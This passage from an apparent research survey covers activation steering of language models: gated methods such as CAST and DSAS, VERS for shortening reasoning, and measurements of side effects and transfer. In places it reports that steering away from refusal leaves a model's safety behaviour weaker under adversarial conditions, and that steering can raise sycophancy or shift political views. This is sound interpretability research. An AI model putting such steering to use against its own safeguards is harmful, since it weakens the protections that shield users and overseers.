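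Kirin also tried using probes to improve Ouro-RLTT's answers. The model solved 38% of a set of logic questions with one pass through its layers and 84% with two. But letting a probe decide which questions received more passes did no better than assigning the extra passes at random.

Adding a direction to the hidden states was no more successful. Kirin tried a probe's weights, the same weights rescaled, the gradient of a probe's score, the difference in means between successful and unsuccessful answers, and three trained adapters. None consistently improved accuracy on new questions. One adapter received higher rewards during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. These tests were small. The directions also came from older probes, so Kirin has not tested whether the direction that predicts success from the first 48 tokens can steer the model.

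## Using a probe to decide when to steer

A fixed vector often does harm on inputs that did not need it. Im and Li, for example, found that adding the difference in means lowered the probability of the target answer on questions where the model already favoured it. A gate makes steering selective by multiplying the push by a number computed from the current hidden state:

h′ = h + α g(h) v

Usually g(h) lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the hidden state stays as it is, and at 1 it gets the full push.

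### A hard threshold: conditional activation steering

The simplest gate turns steering on or off. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) uses one to make models refuse harmful requests. Without a gate, a refusal vector also makes a model refuse harmless requests. For example, a small Qwen model steered without a gate refused to name two countries that use the euro.

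CAST adds a second vector, called the condition vector, which is the direction of greatest variation among the hidden states of 4,050 harmful and 4,050 harmless prompts. At a chosen layer, the software computes the cosine similarity between the current hidden state and the condition vector. If the similarity is on the "harmful" side of a threshold, g changes from 0 to 1 and stays there for the rest of the answer. A grid search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold and which side of the threshold counts as harmful.

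On new prompts, CAST raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful requests, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones. Qwen 1.5's refusal rate rose from 45.8% to 90.7% for harmful requests and from 0% to 2.2% for harmless ones.

However, the harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tried CAST's gate on mathematics questions with Llama 3.1, and many fell in the region where steering switches on, so a low false-alarm rate on one kind of input may not hold for another. *ALTSTEER*'s own gate takes the cosine between the prompt's last hidden state and a refusal direction at each layer, and steers if the average across all layers is positive. This separated mathematics from harmful requests more consistently. But it measures whether the model is already likely to refuse, so it could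 miss harmful requests that the model is likely to answer.

### Probes as continuous gates

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) replaces the on/off switch with a probe's estimated probability. The method, DSAS, trains a logistic probe at each steered layer to separate 32 toxic sentences from 32 harmless ones. It trains the probes on each sentence's average hidden state because the individual words aren't labeled as toxic or harmless. During generation, each layer's probe scores every token, and DSAS uses that score as g to scale the steering at that layer. A token that scores 0.9 gets 90% of the full steering strength, and the next token may get almost none.

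The table compares toxicity scores, in per cent, when steering with a difference in means. For each method, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues chose the steering strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on exam questions by more than 3%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Model | No steering | Ungated | CAST | DSAS |
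|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 11.5 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 11.1 | 9.8 |

CAST did badly on Gemma because its gate seldom fired, so a stronger vector could not help.

The effect on retained ability is easier to see at fixed steering strengths. In the clearest case, on the smaller Qwen model, ungated steering lowered exam accuracy from 60.8% to 55.6%. DSAS at twice the strength lowered it only to 59.7%, with slightly less toxicity than ungated steering. This worked even though the probes classified only 76% to 80% of new comments correctly, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88.

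Another kind of gate is trained on the text the model should produce, without labels for when to steer. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) keeps the vector fixed and learns a strength that depends on the context. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to combine several vectors, such as one for writing in Arabic and one for humour. At each layer, the strength of each vector is w·h + b, which can take any value. Training adjusts w and b to make example completions more probable, with a penalty that keeps the strength near the best constant value.

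When Gurgurov and colleagues steered nine models toward a language and a behaviour at the same time, steering at constant strength scored an average of 49.6 out of 100. Gates trained separately scored 64.8, and gates trained together scored 82.5, since each could adjust to the other's steering. Prompting scored 72.4. On two Llama models, average accuracy on knowledge tests was 70.7% without steering. With one vector, it fell to 62.3% at constant strength and 68.1% with a gate. With two vectors, it fell to 41.6% at constant strength and 63.9% with jointly trained gates.

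These comparisons do not isolate the benefit of reacting to the context, because the gates also learned a different strength for each layer, while constant-strength steering used the same value at every layer. A fairer control would learn only the constants b.

### Gates for single dimensions

Even with a well-timed gate, adding v changes every entry of the hidden state, including entries that contain no information about toxicity or already have a harmless value. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add a gate for each entry:

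h′ = h + α g(h) m(h) ⊙ v

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and m(h) is a list of zeros and ones. An entry gets a 1 only if it passes two tests.

The first test, run once in advance, is whether the entry alone separates toxic from harmless examples. To pass, its AUROC must differ from 0.5 by more than seven times the standard deviation expected by chance. With 700 examples of each class, this means an AUROC below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

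The second test runs at every token. Fereidouni and colleagues fit one bell curve to the entry's values in toxic examples and another to its values in harmless ones, then steer the entry only if its current value is more likely under the toxic curve. For example, if an entry averages 1 in toxic text and 0 in harmless text, with equal spread, the method steers it only when its value is above 0.5. Neither test requires gradient-based training.

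The researchers combined these gates with CAST and DSAS, both of which already had lower perplexity than ungated steering at the same toxicity. Gemma 3 4B wrote toxic continuations 6.52% of the time without steering, 3.52% with DSAS, and 0.48% with DSAS and GAPS together, within the same limits on lost ability as in the DSAS comparison. On Qwen3 1.7B, adding GAPS to DSAS reduced the rate from 4.06% to 2.32%. GAPS also improved CAST on both models.

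The 0.48% result used more of the allowed increase in perplexity, reaching 16.54 compared with 15.76 for DSAS alone. The second test alone gives clearer evidence, because it reduced toxicity to 1.26% with a perplexity of only 15.29. Checking whether an entry currently has a toxic value seems to matter more than identifying which entries can have one.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose steering every input lowers accuracy on unrelated tasks by 5 points. If a probe instead checks each input once and triggers steering on 2% of unrelated inputs, the expected drop is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points. This assumes that steering does as much damage on those inputs as on the average unrelated input. It could do more, because those inputs are the ones that most resemble the probe's target.

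A gate that checks every token has many more chances to fire. With 500 tokens and an independent false-alarm rate of 0.2% per token, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

so the gate fires at least once in 63% of answers. To bring this down to 2%, the rate per token would have to be about 0.004%, or one in 25,000.

The effect of a false alarm also depends on how long the steering lasts. If the gate checks each token separately, it steers only one token in 500 by mistake. If steering stays on once triggered, as in CAST, the same false-alarm rate would steer about 37% of all tokens. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster because neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states, so they would affect fewer answers but more tokens in each.

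A low false-alarm rate is useful only if the gate still fires when steering is needed. Let t be the fraction of those cases in which it fires, and f its false-alarm rate. If benefits and side effects are both proportional to the amount of steering, the gate keeps a fraction t of the benefits and a fraction f of the side effects. When t equals f, the gate has the same effect as reducing the steering strength α.

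### VERS: a direction that shortens reasoning

Toxic prompts usually differ clearly from ordinary ones. Deciding when to steer is harder in VERS, Vitenko's method for shortening chains of thought, because useful and useless doubts occur in the same chain and often start with the same words.

Vitenko builds the steering vector with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes a hidden state in words and the other reconstructs a hidden state from the description. Vitenko applies the pair to the hidden states at 35 paragraph breaks in a single correct solution by Qwen3-1.7B, each just before an expression of doubt.

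The description at each break ended with a prediction of the text to come, which Vitenko replaced with a fixed sentence about continuing the derivation. The second model then reconstructed a hidden state from each version of the description. To get the steering vector, Vitenko subtracted the original reconstruction from the edited one at each break, averaged the differences over the 35 breaks, and scaled the result to length 1. The software adds this vector at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens, scaled to the same length as the hidden state.

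Even a single edit at a quarter of this strength reduced doubt. At paragraph breaks before "Wait", the next paragraph opened with doubt 96.5% of the time without steering, 74.2% with the edit, and 94.1% with a random vector of the same length. Over whole solutions, the averaged vector removed about 90% of the paragraphs that open with doubt.

VERS shortened the chain of thought by more than the removal of paragraphs that open with doubt would explain. In a small test, VERS and a difference-in-means vector both removed about 90% of these paragraphs, but the median chain of thought became 55% shorter with VERS and 27% shorter with the difference in means. Reversing the VERS vector at a quarter of full strength almost doubled the number of these paragraphs.

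On the full GSM8K test, VERS cut token use by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. A prompt asking for concise solutions cut token use by 34.9% and lowered accuracy by 0.09 points. The next table gives the results on the harder MATH-500 problems, of which the unsteered model answered 91.2% correctly.

| Method | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| VERS | 31.3% | −3.05 |
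| Difference in means | 20.1% | −1.45 |
| Prompt for concision | 23.9% | −1.75 |
| Random vectors | −7.6% to −5.2% | 0 to +0.35 |

The random vectors made solutions longer, so a large push does not shorten reasoning by itself.

VERS lowered scores more on harder problems, from no loss on the easiest of MATH-500's five levels to 8.2 points on the hardest. Larger models had similar losses on competition problems. To use the vector in each larger model, Vitenko converted it with a linear map fitted to the original and larger models' hidden states on the same text, and tuned the steering strength for each model.

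| Model | MATH: tokens saved | MATH: accuracy change | Competitions: tokens saved | Competitions: accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.2% | −2.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The larger models' small drops in accuracy on MATH are weak evidence that steering leaves their reasoning unharmed, because they solve about 98% to 99% of those problems without steering. When steered, the 1.7B model switched into Chinese in 37% of its solutions to competition problems.

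VERS can shorten reasoning with less loss of accuracy than stopping early. In another test, Vitenko let the model reason until four forced answers in a row agreed. Returning that answer immediately lowered accuracy by 13.7 points compared with normal reasoning, so the model often still corrected itself when it kept reasoning. Continuing with VERS cut the remaining reasoning by 75% and changed accuracy by −0.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to +2.7).

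### Useful and redundant doubt give the same direction

The losses on hard problems suggest that VERS removes checks the model needs. To find these checks, Vitenko compared the model's forced answers before and after each of 43,539 doubts in its unsteered reasoning. Only 1.8% of the doubts were productive (wrong before, right after), while 41.4% were redundant (right both times). In another 55.6%, the answer was wrong both times.

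Vitenko first tried to make the vector itself selective by rebuilding it only from breaks before redundant doubts. The new vector had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99 with one built only from productive doubts. On hard MATH problems, the new vector saved 30.2% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, while the original saved 29.5% and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

The two vectors are probably so similar because both represent the same change, from being about to doubt to carrying on. Suppose this shared change is (1, 0), and the two kinds of doubt shift it slightly in opposite directions, to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The cosine between these vectors is 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98. Steering along either vector mostly suppresses doubt in general.

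A probe can still distinguish the two kinds of doubt. In this example, their averages differ by 0.2 along the second axis. If individual states are normally distributed along that axis with a standard deviation of 0.21, a probe that uses only that axis has an AUROC of 0.75. Vitenko's actual probe had the same AUROC when predicting whether a coming doubt would be productive or redundant. A probe can use a small difference that hardly affects an average direction, so Vitenko's next attempt used a probe as a gate to decide when to steer.

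### The gate against random skipping

At every paragraph break, a second probe predicted whether a productive doubt would come next, with an AUROC of 0.84 on held-out questions. When the probe's score was high, the software did not steer at that break or the next three.

The right control for this gate skips breaks at random while applying the same total amount of steering. Suppose steering at every break lowers accuracy by 4 points and cuts token use by 30%. A gate that leaves half the breaks unsteered might lower accuracy by only 2 points, but skipping half of them at random could have a similar effect, so comparing the gate only with full steering would be misleading.

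Vitenko's control also skipped blocks of four breaks but started them at random. It left 28.2% of breaks unsteered, compared with 27.8% for the gate, so the two differed mainly in where the skipped blocks began. If the probe had identified the right places to start skipping, the gate should have been more accurate than the control.

On 400 hard MATH problems, accuracy was 86.75% with the gate and 87.75% with random skipping. The 95% interval for the difference is −2.7 to +0.6 points, so the gate is unlikely to improve accuracy substantially over random skipping. The gate also saved fewer tokens, 20.1% compared with 29.5%. The next table shows the average number of doubts left in each solution.

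| Steering | Productive doubts | Redundant doubts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 21.1 |
| At every eligible break | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| Random skipping | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| Probe gate | 0.48 | 7.6 |

The gate kept twice as many productive doubts as random skipping did, but also 2.6 times as many redundant ones. It often fired at the start of a run of doubts, and skipping four breaks let much of the run continue.

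The rarity of productive doubts also explains why an AUROC of 0.84 was not enough, since only about 0.5% of breaks come before one. On unsteered reasoning, the gate fired at 10% of breaks and caught 37% of the productive doubts, which implies that only about 2% of its firings were correct. This result comes from one gate on one small model, so a better probe or a shorter skip might still work. A forced answer is also an imperfect label, because the model might have corrected the error later without that doubt.

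### When a gate selects and when it only weakens steering

A gate reduces side effects when it turns steering on much more often where steering helps than where steering hurts. This is easiest when the need for steering depends on the input as a whole, as with the harmful requests in the CAST experiments.

When a gate decides when to steer, its timing can matter more than the choice of vector. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested gated steering on AI agents to reduce how often an overseer had to intervene. In one comparison, the gate fired at the same points for two vectors. The vector for writing style reduced interventions by 89%, while the vector for the behaviour itself reduced them by 63%.

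A gate with little useful information only weakens the steering. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues showed this by adding noise to their probes' training data. As the noise grew, the probes' scores moved towards 0.5 for every token, and DSAS behaved like ungated steering at half strength. Similarly, in Liu's medical experiments, even a strict threshold steered 61% of tokens, and gating removed most of the harm but did not significantly improve accuracy.

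A test of a gate therefore has to control for the amount of steering. Random skipping does this for VERS. The DSAS and GAPS studies vary the steering strength α to compare gated and ungated steering at the same toxicity. In those comparisons, gated steering usually preserved more of the model's ability than ungated steering, which a reduction in steering alone cannot explain.

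## Measured damage to unrelated abilities

How much damage a gate can prevent depends on how much damage ungated steering causes. Researchers measure that damage by steering a model towards one thing and testing it on others, such as fluency, knowledge, arithmetic and safety. The losses depend heavily on the test, and a vector that hardly affects multiple-choice scores can still ruin longer written answers. Most of the studies build their vectors from class means, and only three also test vectors taken from a probe's weights.

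### Good detectors, weak steering vectors

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two directions on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, they had GPT-4o-mini write 72 responses that included it, and collected 72 ordinary responses from the model to be steered. They then computed a difference in means and trained a linear probe at two layers in each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

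The two directions detected the concepts equally well. On new texts, the average AUROC was 0.942 for the difference in means and 0.940 for the probe, and the gap was not statistically significant. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so the test was fairly easy even though it included texts that used a related word in a different sense.

For the steering test, the models followed everyday instructions while the vector pushed them to bring in the concept. A language model rated how clearly each response expressed the concept (C), how well it related to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F), each from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

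score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any of the three ratings is zero. A response rated 2 for the concept and for fluency but 1 for the instruction scores 1.5.

The difference in means scored 0.239 on average and the probe weights 0.098, and the difference in means scored higher at all four layers. Prompting the model to mention the concept scored 0.894. Wu and colleagues also chose features of a sparse autoencoder by how well they detected a concept, and these steered slightly worse than features chosen by their text labels (0.157 compared with 0.165).

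Probe weights may have scored low partly because of how the steering strength was set. Wu and colleagues scaled both vectors to length 1, then multiplied each by the highest activation along it in the detection texts and by one of 14 factors. Hidden states tend to vary little along a probe's weights, so the same factor may have shifted them less in that direction than along the other vector.

The harmonic mean also combines success and damage in one score, so a response scores zero whether it never mentions the concept or mentions it in unreadable text. Wu and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found a tradeoff between controlling a model and preserving its abilities. One is *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), in which Bhalla and colleagues compared probes with other intervention tools.

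### SteerScope: 23 methods and eleven kinds of side effect

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures the intended effect of steering separately from its side effects. Its test suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models. Eleven of the suite's 15 measures are for side effects, and these include relevance to the instruction, fluency, knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (MATH), following exact instructions (IFEval), social bias and refusal.

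The table gives results for English prompts on 50 concepts, with each method at the strength that gave it the best overall score. Each figure is a change from the unsteered model on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Model | Method | Concept expression | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Difference in means | +0.31 | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Probe weights | +0.11 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
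| Gemma 2 2B | Prompting | +0.96 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Difference in means | +0.46 | −0.38 | −0.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Probe weights | +0.23 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompting | +1.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

The probe weights did less damage in most cells, but they also had much less effect. To adjust roughly for this, we can add the losses in relevance and fluency and divide by the gain in concept expression. On the 2B model, the difference in means lost 1.7 points for each point gained, and the probe weights lost 2.1. On the 9B model, the losses were 1.1 and 1.3 points. The difference in means therefore did somewhat less total damage per point gained, although on the 9B model it lost more relevance per point gained than the probe weights did.

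This calculation cannot replace a comparison at equal effect, because damage may not grow in proportion to the effect. The probe worked best on the 9B model at the highest strength tested, so a higher strength might have worked better. Yang and colleagues plot each method's losses in knowledge, mathematics and following exact instructions against its effect, but they give no figures for either direction, so there is no numerical comparison of the two at equal effect for these abilities.

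When Yang and colleagues used 24 examples per concept instead of 144, the two vectors had almost no benefit on the 2B model. The difference in means raised its overall score by 0.03, and the probe weights raised it by 0.01. On the 9B model, the gains were 0.21 and 0.14, respectively.

Yang and colleagues summarise side effects by dividing the loss on each of the eleven measures by that measure's range and averaging the results. By this standard, no activation steering method had a larger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects. The strongest competitor to prompting was A-PSR, which adds a learned vector at every layer and adjusts its strength to the current hidden state. On the 9B model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points, with an average side effect of 0.12.

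An average of 0.12 could describe different kinds of damage. If one of the eleven measures fell across its whole range and the others stayed the same, the average would be 0.09. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights for the measures. When they drew the weights evenly from all possible combinations, in more than 99.8% of cases no method beat prompting on both effect and side effects. When they concentrated the weights on a few measures, this fell to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore find a steering method that does better than prompting.

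The task also favored prompting. A chat model can simply follow an instruction to bring a named concept into its answer, but it is much harder to write a prompt that stops only the useless doubts in a chain of thought. Because a prompt has no strength setting, it cannot reach the larger effects that some steering methods achieved while doing more damage to unrelated abilities.

Methods that learn their interventions generally had better tradeoffs than those that compute a direction from averages or other statistics. The probe is an exception, as it learns its weights from labels for existing text rather than from the text the model should write. Training on the desired text can also fail. In AxBench, a vector trained only to make example responses more probable had the lowest steering score, 0.026.

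SteerScope probably understates the damage to difficult reasoning, because its mathematics test uses only problems from the easiest of MATH's five levels. VERS, for example, lowered accuracy more on harder problems.

### Choosing a strength under a loss budget

SteerScope shows how side effects grow with steering strength, but anyone using a vector has to choose one strength. Raj proposes a four-step procedure that sets a limit on acceptable damage before choosing the strength.

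1. Raj builds a CAA vector for a behaviour from one set of questions, and uses a second set to find the layer where the vector has the most effect.
2. At that layer, Raj tries four strengths in each direction and measures the change in accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation).
3. A strength is allowed if, on all three benchmarks, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change is within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj picks the allowed strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, or zero if steering offers no allowed benefit.
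4. Raj then freezes the layer and strength and tests them on new questions. The choice survives if the vector still has a clear effect on the behaviour and all three benchmarks are still within the budget.

Raj applied this to seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, steering in both directions, which makes 56 combinations.

| Budget | Combinations with a nonzero strength | Survived the retest | Share of nonzero choices | Share of all 56 |
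|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Across the 109 different interventions Raj selected, steering raised the average probability of the intended answer by almost the same amount on the new questions (12.4 points) as on the selection questions (12.5 points). At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 nonzero choices still had their intended effect, but only nine stayed within the loss budget.

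Some of these failures may be due to chance. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 4% of 1,500 questions, half of them for the better and half for the worse. Average accuracy stays the same, but the standard error of the change is

√(0.04 / 1500) ≈ 0.0052

or about half a point. The 95% interval then extends about 1 point below zero, so a harmless vector would fail a 1-point budget about half the time. Raj acknowledges that the strictest budget is sensitive to this uncertainty.

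Choosing the largest effect that the budget allows makes failures more likely, because Raj tends to pick strengths close to the limit, including some that passed only because of a lucky sample. That luck doesn't carry over to new questions, so the retest is necessary. A loss measured on the same questions used to choose the strength is likely to be too low.

### Is the effect specific to the vector?

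A large push in any direction might change a model's answers, so Raj compared the frozen vectors with three kinds of control. The first is a random vector of the same length. The second uses the original question pairs but randomly swaps the positive and negative examples in about half of them before averaging. The third is a random vector whose strength Raj adjusted until it disturbed the model as much as the real vector did on unrelated prompts. Raj measured this disturbance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

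Raj drew 20 vectors of each kind for every intervention. The real vectors moved the answers by 8 to 17 points on average, depending on the model. The table gives the range across the four models for each control.

| Control | Average effect of the control (points) | Interventions where the real vector beat the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | −0.1 to 0.4 | 91% to 100% |
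| Swapped labels | −1.1 to 0.9 | 53% to 96% |
| Random, same divergence | 0.0 to 1.4 | 80% to 91% |

The learned direction therefore matters, and neither the length of the steering vector nor a general disturbance to the model explains the change in behaviour. The third control is the most demanding because two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts.

The swapped-label vectors had almost no effect on average, but they were the hardest to beat in individual cases. One likely reason is that randomly swapping the labels shrinks the difference shared by all pairs about as much as averaging shrinks the noise. Raj then scales the result back to full length, so it can still point partly along the real vector or partly against it, and its effects can be large in either direction but cancel on average.

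Raj used the controls to test the intended effect but did not report the controls' accuracy on the three benchmarks. It is therefore unclear how much of the lost ability comes from the learned direction and how much would result from any equally disruptive change to the activations.

### Damage outside the budget

Interventions selected with the 3-point budget still damaged other abilities. Raj tested them on two tasks not used in the selection. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell by 10.2 points on average. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.6%. Pushes that were larger relative to the hidden state usually raised perplexity more, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

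The GSM8K result is less certain than the average makes it look. Raj used the same 64 problems for every intervention, so one answer changes a score by 1.6 points, and the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations.

A larger loss on written mathematics is plausible, though, because a written solution contains many steps, all produced under steering, while a multiple-choice question can be scored from the probabilities of a few answer tokens. If steering added a 1% chance of an uncorrected error to each of ten steps, about 10% of otherwise correct solutions would fail. Liu's medical questions also required written reasoning, and one fixed vector lowered accuracy on them by 12 points.

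Free-form answers showed other problems that multiple-choice tests can't detect. Llama 3.1 failed to finish its answer within 4,096 tokens on seven of 24 prompts when Raj steered it against refusal, and on five of 24 when Raj steered it towards hallucination (making up facts). Averaged over the four models, steering towards hallucination and steering against it both raised the hallucination rating, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. On multiple-choice questions, however, the same kind of vector could move the answers in either direction.

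Raj tested only difference-in-means vectors, so there are no matching survival rates for vectors made from probe weights. Researchers could also apply the procedure to read-only probes, with the threshold in place of the steering strength. For example, they could choose an early-stopping threshold on mathematics problems, freeze it and then measure the accuracy lost on law or programming questions. AxBench, SteerScope and Raj's study do not include such a test.

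### Relevance and coherence across 50 behaviours

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 targets, including personality traits, writing styles, pirates and Marie Curie. They computed each steering vector as a difference in mean activations at layer 15. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100 on the target trait, relevance to the question and coherence.

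Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that received a prompt instead. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 for the prompted models. Bas and Novak did not compare the steered answers with ordinary unsteered ones, so these gaps do not show how much steering alone lowered the scores. Their averages also cover all trials, including those at steering strengths far above the best one.

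As steering strength increased, the target trait first became more pronounced and then faded, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. Most targets peaked at low to moderate strength, though some simple formatting habits benefited from stronger steering.

The results also depended on the kind of target. Steering matched or slightly beat prompting on personality traits (90.8 compared with 87.9 for the same Llama model) and on undesirable behaviours such as sycophancy (71.3 compared with 69.4). On public figures, it scored 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can change a general disposition but cannot supply facts, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. However, they steered at only one layer, and another might have suited these targets better.

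Across the 50 targets, how well a vector separated positive from negative examples did not predict how strongly the intended trait appeared in the steered answers (correlation of −0.05). Unintended effects are harder to predict than intended ones because so many behaviours might change.

### Forecasting side effects with probes

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering towards one behaviour changes 66 others. They computed difference-in-means steering vectors for behaviours such as thoroughness, showing initiative and admitting uncertainty in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered each model with the roughly 50 vectors that reliably changed their target behaviour, at five strengths that kept the text readable. Another language model rated every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

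Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, while random vectors changed the ratings by about 0.007 points. Not every change was harmful, since a vector could make the model more thorough or more open about uncertainty.

About 64% of the variation in these effects lay along a single axis, from long, explanatory answers to short ones. A vector for one kind of helpfulness may therefore also make the model explain more, take more initiative and write less concisely. Response length alone accounted for at most 19% of the effects.

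Side effects also depended on which of two behaviours the researchers steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs. The cosine similarity between two steering vectors cannot predict these opposite effects, because it is the same whichever behaviour is steered. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%.

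The forecasting method of Ong and colleagues avoids this symmetry by using a steering vector for one behaviour and a probe for the other. It needs only unsteered text, and its forecast for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

r_j · (W v_i)

Here v_i is the steering vector for behaviour i, and r_j contains the weights of a linear probe that predicts the rating of behaviour j from a hidden state four or five layers later. The linear map W predicts the later hidden state from the earlier one. Multiplying v_i by W estimates how steering changes the later hidden state, and the probe uses that estimate to predict whether behaviour j will increase or decrease. Exchanging i and j gives r_i · (W v_j), which uses a different vector and a different probe, so the two predictions can have opposite signs.

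A probe suits this task because its weights only have to measure a change in the hidden state. The method can also predict effects on behaviours that the model cannot be steered towards.

Among the 10% of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Its ranking of all side effects was much less precise. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.79 to 0.91 between two separate sets of measurements. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model for which the probes worked well.

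The method was also worse at finding the largest side effects than simply averaging how much each behaviour had changed under other vectors. That average requires steering experiments, but its better performance suggests that some behaviours are easy to disturb whichever vector is used.

Most of the forecasting error seems to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues steered the model and gave the probes the actual change in its hidden states, the rankings were hardly better than with the predicted change. The forecasts could help someone decide which behaviours to test first, but they are not accurate enough to replace the tests.

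### Side effects on safety

Changes in behaviour can matter more than lost accuracy when they affect safety. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, used five steering methods to change refusal, bias or hallucination in three models, and then tested the models on 18 datasets. They summarise the unintended changes as

√(average of (steered score − original score)²)

over all the datasets outside the steered area. Squaring means that improvements and losses count equally and that a few large changes weigh more than many small ones.

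Reasoning changed least, by less than 2% in every case. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and in moral and political judgments. These changes exceeded 10% on Llama 3.1 8B and reached about 5% on the other two models. In the worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76%. Steering against hallucination also shifted a model's agreement with political statements, by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

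The small changes in reasoning do not contradict Raj's loss on GSM8K. Siu and colleagues mainly used multiple-choice tests of reasoning, and they had discarded any vector that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering often had more of the intended effect, but the unintended changes often more than doubled. A gate reduced these changes for refusal and hallucination, but worked less well for bias because it turned steering on too often.

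None of the five methods steers along a probe's weights. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, include both probe weights and the difference in means among their five methods. They distinguish three things that steering should leave intact:

- general abilities, which they measure with perplexity, MMLU and GSM8K;
- closely related behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests when the aim is to stop a model refusing harmless ones;
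- the same related behaviour under unfamiliar or adversarial conditions.

Goyal and Daumé steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests, and all the methods they tried worked. The models largely kept their general abilities and still refused ordinary harmful requests, but their safety behaviour became substantially less reliable under adversarial conditions. This happened even with vectors built specifically to preserve refusal of harmful requests.

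The same pattern appeared in a task unrelated to refusal. Goyal and Daumé steered models to trust a supplied passage when it contradicted what they had learned in training, for example because it had newer information. The models followed such passages more often and still answered well without one, but irrelevant or misleading passages also influenced them more.

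## Transfer to new inputs, tasks and models

Researchers usually build a steering vector or probe from a few hundred or a few thousand examples, then test it on more examples from the same source. Users' prompts differ from these examples, including in language and subject, and developers eventually replace the model. Steering vectors are often unreliable even on inputs from the same source. Probes usually do well on those inputs but can lose much of their accuracy on other kinds of text.

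### Inputs that a vector pushes the wrong way

Early studies of steering mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each input. They built CAA vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, many of them about a model's personality and attitudes, in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they calculated how much higher the model scored the target answer than the other answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a straight line to the seven values, so its slope estimates how much the score difference changes per unit of steering strength. A negative slope means that the vector steers the model away from the target answer.

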